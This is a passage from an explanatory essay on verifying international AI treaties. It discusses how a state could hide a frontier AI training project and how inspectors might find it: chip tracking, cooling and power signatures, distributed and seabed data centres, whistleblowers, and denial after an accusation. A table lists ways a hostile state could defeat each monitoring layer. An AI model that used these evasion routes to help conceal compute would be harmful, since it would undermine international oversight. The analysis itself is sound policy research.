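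"Insurmountable" is a strong word for a prediction based on one agreement and several failed negotiations. Vaynman and Volpe made their own classification of the technologies, and they acknowledge that politics also affects the outcome. They were writing about military uses of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their two questions to developing superintelligence and reaches a more hopeful answer. It agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres unlike those for most civilian AI, and that no army or business can depend on a system that nobody has built yet. Inspectors could visit the training site without seeing military systems, as long as the owner kept the two apart.

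The paper also argues that verification needn't be perfect, because the race is so dangerous that each side would rather stop if the other did. In its example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone scores 2, and a side that holds back alone scores 0. With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. The threshold is this low because the paper assumes that winning the race is almost as bad as losing it. A leader who expected to control the system would reject that assumption.

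The claim that superintelligence research would stand out is also doubtful, because the largest training runs today produce commercial models that millions of businesses use. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that AI research needs relatively few chips and appears harder to detect than the activities that past treaties covered. In that respect, the research is more like germ weapons than missiles.

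*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the two fields probably share important problems, such as protecting secrets and checking a whole country's stock of dual-use equipment, but that governments were less willing to pay for verification of AI because they gave its risks lower priority. It expects this to change if the risks become more pressing. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) considers hardware that could automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code, which would let a government prove its compliance while showing a rival's inspectors much less. The factory-gate sensor of 1987 did the same for missiles, but the task was easier because an owner can't change a missile's size and shape without building a different missile.

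## Whether a secret government AI project could be found

A government that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have to hide thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity use as a small town's, and cooling equipment, none of which a germ-weapons laboratory needs. Whether these would reveal the project depends mainly on its size. Better algorithms keep reducing how large a dangerous project needs to be, and a government can hide one in places that a company can't, such as military bases.

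### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues separate checking the computing that a state declares from finding computing it doesn't declare. The first task includes confirming that the declared models meet the rules, for example by passing a test of whether they help people build weapons. The second includes finding large collections of scattered chips.

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and says they were used throughout March to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could pick some of the logged work at random, run it again on chips they trust and compare the answers. A match would show that the logged work was real, but the log might cover only 12,000 of the chips, so the inspectors would also compare the site's power use with what the logged work should have needed. Neither check would detect a data centre that the state had not declared.

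Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of checks, all aimed at projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it works | Ready to use? | How a hostile state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but not secure enough for this job | Tamper with the chip, or get a supplier to build in a back door |
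| Network taps | A device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | No | Tamper with the device, or disguise the data |
| Sensors | Meters estimate the total computing, and trusted chips repeat a sample of the declared work | No | Write code that passes the repeat test while doing something else |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Yes | Choose loyal staff and frighten the rest |
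| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Yes | Coach the staff to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | Keep the project off networks and hunt for spies |

Baker and colleagues think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, but they expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make much more progress. For now, inspectors would have to rely on people, and nobody knows how well that works against a determined government. The technical layers also help least with hidden sites, since a meter can't monitor a chip it isn't attached to.

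### Silencing the people who know

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find a covert project. It suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as buyers of chips.

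These methods work best when the government helps to catch the offender. A government that is itself the offender can choose staff whose families it can threaten, keep them on a closed site, search their phones and treat any contact with inspectors as treason. It can also tell most of them that they are working on something else, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme did. The paper suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors, but this safeguard could deter frightened witnesses, who would have to answer in front of an official of the state they might accuse.

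A secret project is much more likely to leak if many people know about it. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, a project known to 1,000 people has about a 63 percent chance of leaking each year. A project known to only 50 has about a 5 percent chance, and is more likely than not to stay secret for 13 years. A state that frightens everyone involved makes each of them less likely to talk, so the real odds could be worse for inspectors.

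AI may reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that most AI research now needs both experts and computing, but that once AI systems can do the research, a covert project would need only the computing. Fewer people could then defect and reveal the project, though it would still need electricians, guards and people to replace broken chips.

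Spies can discover a secret project that the public knows nothing about. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and it stayed out of the newspapers until the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, Soviet agents had been reporting on it for years. Spying of this kind may be enough for a treaty between rivals, but the rest of the world would have to decide which country's intelligence agency to believe.

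### How small a site can be and still be seen

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, grouped by purpose: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each purpose, it examines how small a facility can be before the measures stop working.

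As facilities shrink, inspectors first lose the ability to find hidden chips. Monitoring known chips and controlling the production of new ones become more expensive but remain possible, because monitors can check each known chip separately and very few companies make chips. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors controlled all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

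The search would depend mostly on heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a building that small would look unusual. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

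Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other sources can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They base the satellite figure on one program that looks for data centres in images. It found every site above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample and missed all four smaller sites. They acknowledge that this is thin evidence for a threshold. Intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites.

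Deliberate concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A steady load of 10 MW is easy to spot in a power company's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. Inspectors can also see those records only if the power company cooperates, and in many countries the state owns the power company.

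Sales records could also help reveal a secret project, though large numbers of chips have already evaded export controls. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly what Elon Musk's xAI owned at the time. Investigators later found evidence of nearly 300,000 of them, but it is easier to discover that chips are missing than to find the building they went to.

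Koopmanschap and Barten report that the same group had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15 percent. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That million is a very high upper limit on the number of chips one state could hide.

### What 10,000 chips could train

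A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 13 MW for servers, networking and cooling, though estimates range from 10 to 15 MW. Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips wait for data and parts fail. If the chips average 40 percent of their peak, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The table applies the same assumptions to sites of other sizes.

| Chips at one site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in six months | What an outsider could see without concealment |
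|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 6 × 10²⁶ | A very large site with its own power supply lines |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 6 × 10²⁵ | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 4 weeks | 6 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | 9 to 10 months | 6 × 10²³ | A container with air conditioning |

The calculation assumes that one training run uses the whole site. If the chips ran at 20 percent of their peak speed, every run would take twice as long. Training partly in less precise arithmetic, which an H100 can do about twice as fast, would shorten the runs. Neither change would alter the overall conclusion.

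In six months, a site at the edge of what satellites can find could do about as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A newer model trained with the same amount of computing would probably be better, because algorithms have improved since GPT-5 was released.

A low cap on training is therefore hard to enforce. The site would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in three days. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set their caps at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would take about eight years to reach. Satellites could probably enforce the higher cap, but it would allow training runs 15 times the size of GPT-5's. MIRI's cap would stop much more, but it relies on the draft's registration rule for clusters above 16 H100s. Enforcing that rule depends on sales records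 and informants, because satellites cannot identify clusters that small.

A cap would restrain companies even if a state could break it in secret. Companies earn money from models by selling access to them, and customers and rivals would soon notice a model much better than the rules allowed. An intelligence agency does not need to sell access, so it could more easily keep such a model secret.

### Scattered sites and sites under the sea

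*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether a developer could avoid the registration rule in MIRI's draft by spreading its chips across sites. It finds a large gap in the draft, which goes against the interest of MIRI, where Rahman works. In the simulation, the developer has two years, and each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary home internet connection. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed, average them and continue training.

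Two such sites, with hardware worth $1.6 million, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Passing 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and passing 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites, about 75,000 chips and $3.8 billion. The larger runs are inefficient because copies of the model that train separately drift apart and small sites can't hold large models. The 10²⁶ run would produce a model only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single place.

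These numbers go well beyond what anyone has tried. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies, and the largest published run of this kind used less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The result for 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore much more reliable than the one for 10²⁶.

Rahman doubts internet monitoring would help, since the traffic is encrypted and small enough to look like a household's. Keeping track of chips would help more, because a scattered project needs more of them. Future chips could also answer coded signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If thousands of chips stopped replying, inspectors would know something was wrong, though not where the chips had gone.

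A government could avoid much of the inefficiency of splitting a project across sites by connecting them with its own cables. It could put 1,000 chips at each of 75 army bases, and none of the bases would have cooling equipment that stood out. This would take more guards and technicians than a single site, and each extra person might reveal the project.

The seabed seems a promising place to hide a data center because cold water removes the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s there. Cooling and power would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained a large Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Technicians fix many such faults by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which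 they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

Once such a site was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. Currents would spread the heat until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than the sea's natural variation. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of the transformers, but it would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make the same hum. The project would be easiest to detect during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 could lay the power cables it would need.

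Teague and colleagues conclude that a data centre would be much easier to hide in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed. Trucks could deliver the equipment in normal shipments, and staff could come and go without attracting attention. Teague and colleagues don't estimate how often inspectors would find such a site, though that rate would matter more to a treaty than anything about the seabed.

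### Whether a hidden project would fall behind

A hidden project might not matter if it stayed too small to catch up. That is part of the case for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published as a recommendation in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two countries would move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both could inspect. Companies could keep training better models there, up to a limit that the governments would raise together.

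Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, summarises the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a state using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The supplement estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

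In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The open laboratories would have 200 times as much computing power for research. An experiment that occupied all their chips for a day would take the hidden project more than six months. The project could run smaller experiments, but some improvements work only at large scale, and it could make far fewer attempts to find those.

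The estimate has several weak points. Losing track of only 1.5 percent of chips would be a big improvement on recent enforcement, if Epoch AI is right that smugglers moved about 3 percent into China. An agreement that put inspectors in the factories would be stricter than today's export controls, but chips already sold would be the hardest to find. A project with 500,000 chips would also be large, and could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in six days under the assumptions in the table.

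A better algorithm could also make up for a shortage of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the online discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Neither had direct evidence about undiscovered methods, and both could be right about different kinds of progress.

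A hidden project's slow progress also protects a treaty only if other developers keep advancing. Under Plan A, the open laboratories would keep improving, so a hidden project would have to improve faster than they did to catch up. Under MIRI's halt they would stop, and a hidden project with 1 percent of the world's chips could eventually overtake them. MIRI's plan therefore depends more on finding the project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests, as a partial answer, that criminal penalties might cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. It calls this estimate speculative, and a government running a secret project wouldn't prosecute its own staff.

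### When the state denies it

Finding a suspicious site doesn't show what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW. Suppose there are 1,000, and one houses a secret project. If a detection method has a 90 percent chance of flagging that site and a 2 percent chance of flagging each of the others, it will flag about 20 of the others, so any one flagged site has only about a 4 percent chance of housing the project. Investigators would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

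A state accused of running a secret AI project can flatly deny the accusation, as Moscow did after the 1990 protest over its germ weapons. It can also say that the building is a bank's backup centre or is used for codebreaking. Even if the codebreaking claim were true, the state couldn't prove it without revealing secrets. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites, which were hard to mistake for anything else. A photograph of an AI project would show only a warehouse with chillers on the roof. Better evidence might come from an informant, but publishing it would expose them.

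An inspection could reveal a secret project if the state allowed inspectors in. MIRI's draft would give the host 24 hours' notice. An operator could erase the records of a training run in that time, but could hardly remove 10,000 chips, or about 1,250 servers, without attracting attention. If the rule only capped training, inspectors would find a room full of idle machines and no proof of a breach. A rule that makes states register their chips is much easier to enforce here, because having undeclared chips is a breach regardless of how they were used.

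If the state refused the inspection, its rivals could treat the refusal as an admission, but they would still have to decide to act. This changes the earlier calculation, in which inspectors must catch more than half of secret projects to deter cheating when the gain from cheating equals the penalty. If inspectors find 90 percent of projects but only half of those findings lead to a penalty, a cheating state faces a 45 percent chance of punishment, which is too low to deter it. A state with a veto, many allies or a large nuclear arsenal can lower that chance further without hiding its project any better.

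A rival that was sure of its own evidence could resume its own development, stop selling chips to the offender or sabotage the site without anyone else's approval. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would deter a state, and each of these has drawbacks. Resuming development would end the agreement. Sabotage could hit an innocent data centre, such as a bank's, which would make it harder for the government responsible to win support for its next accusation.

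MIRI's draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, but a site with 10,000 chips can pass the cap in three days. Once training ends, staff can copy the weights to a few drives and take them elsewhere, so destroying the building wouldn't destroy the model. Seizing the chips would still slow the project, because a state needs them to run many copies of the model or to train the next one.
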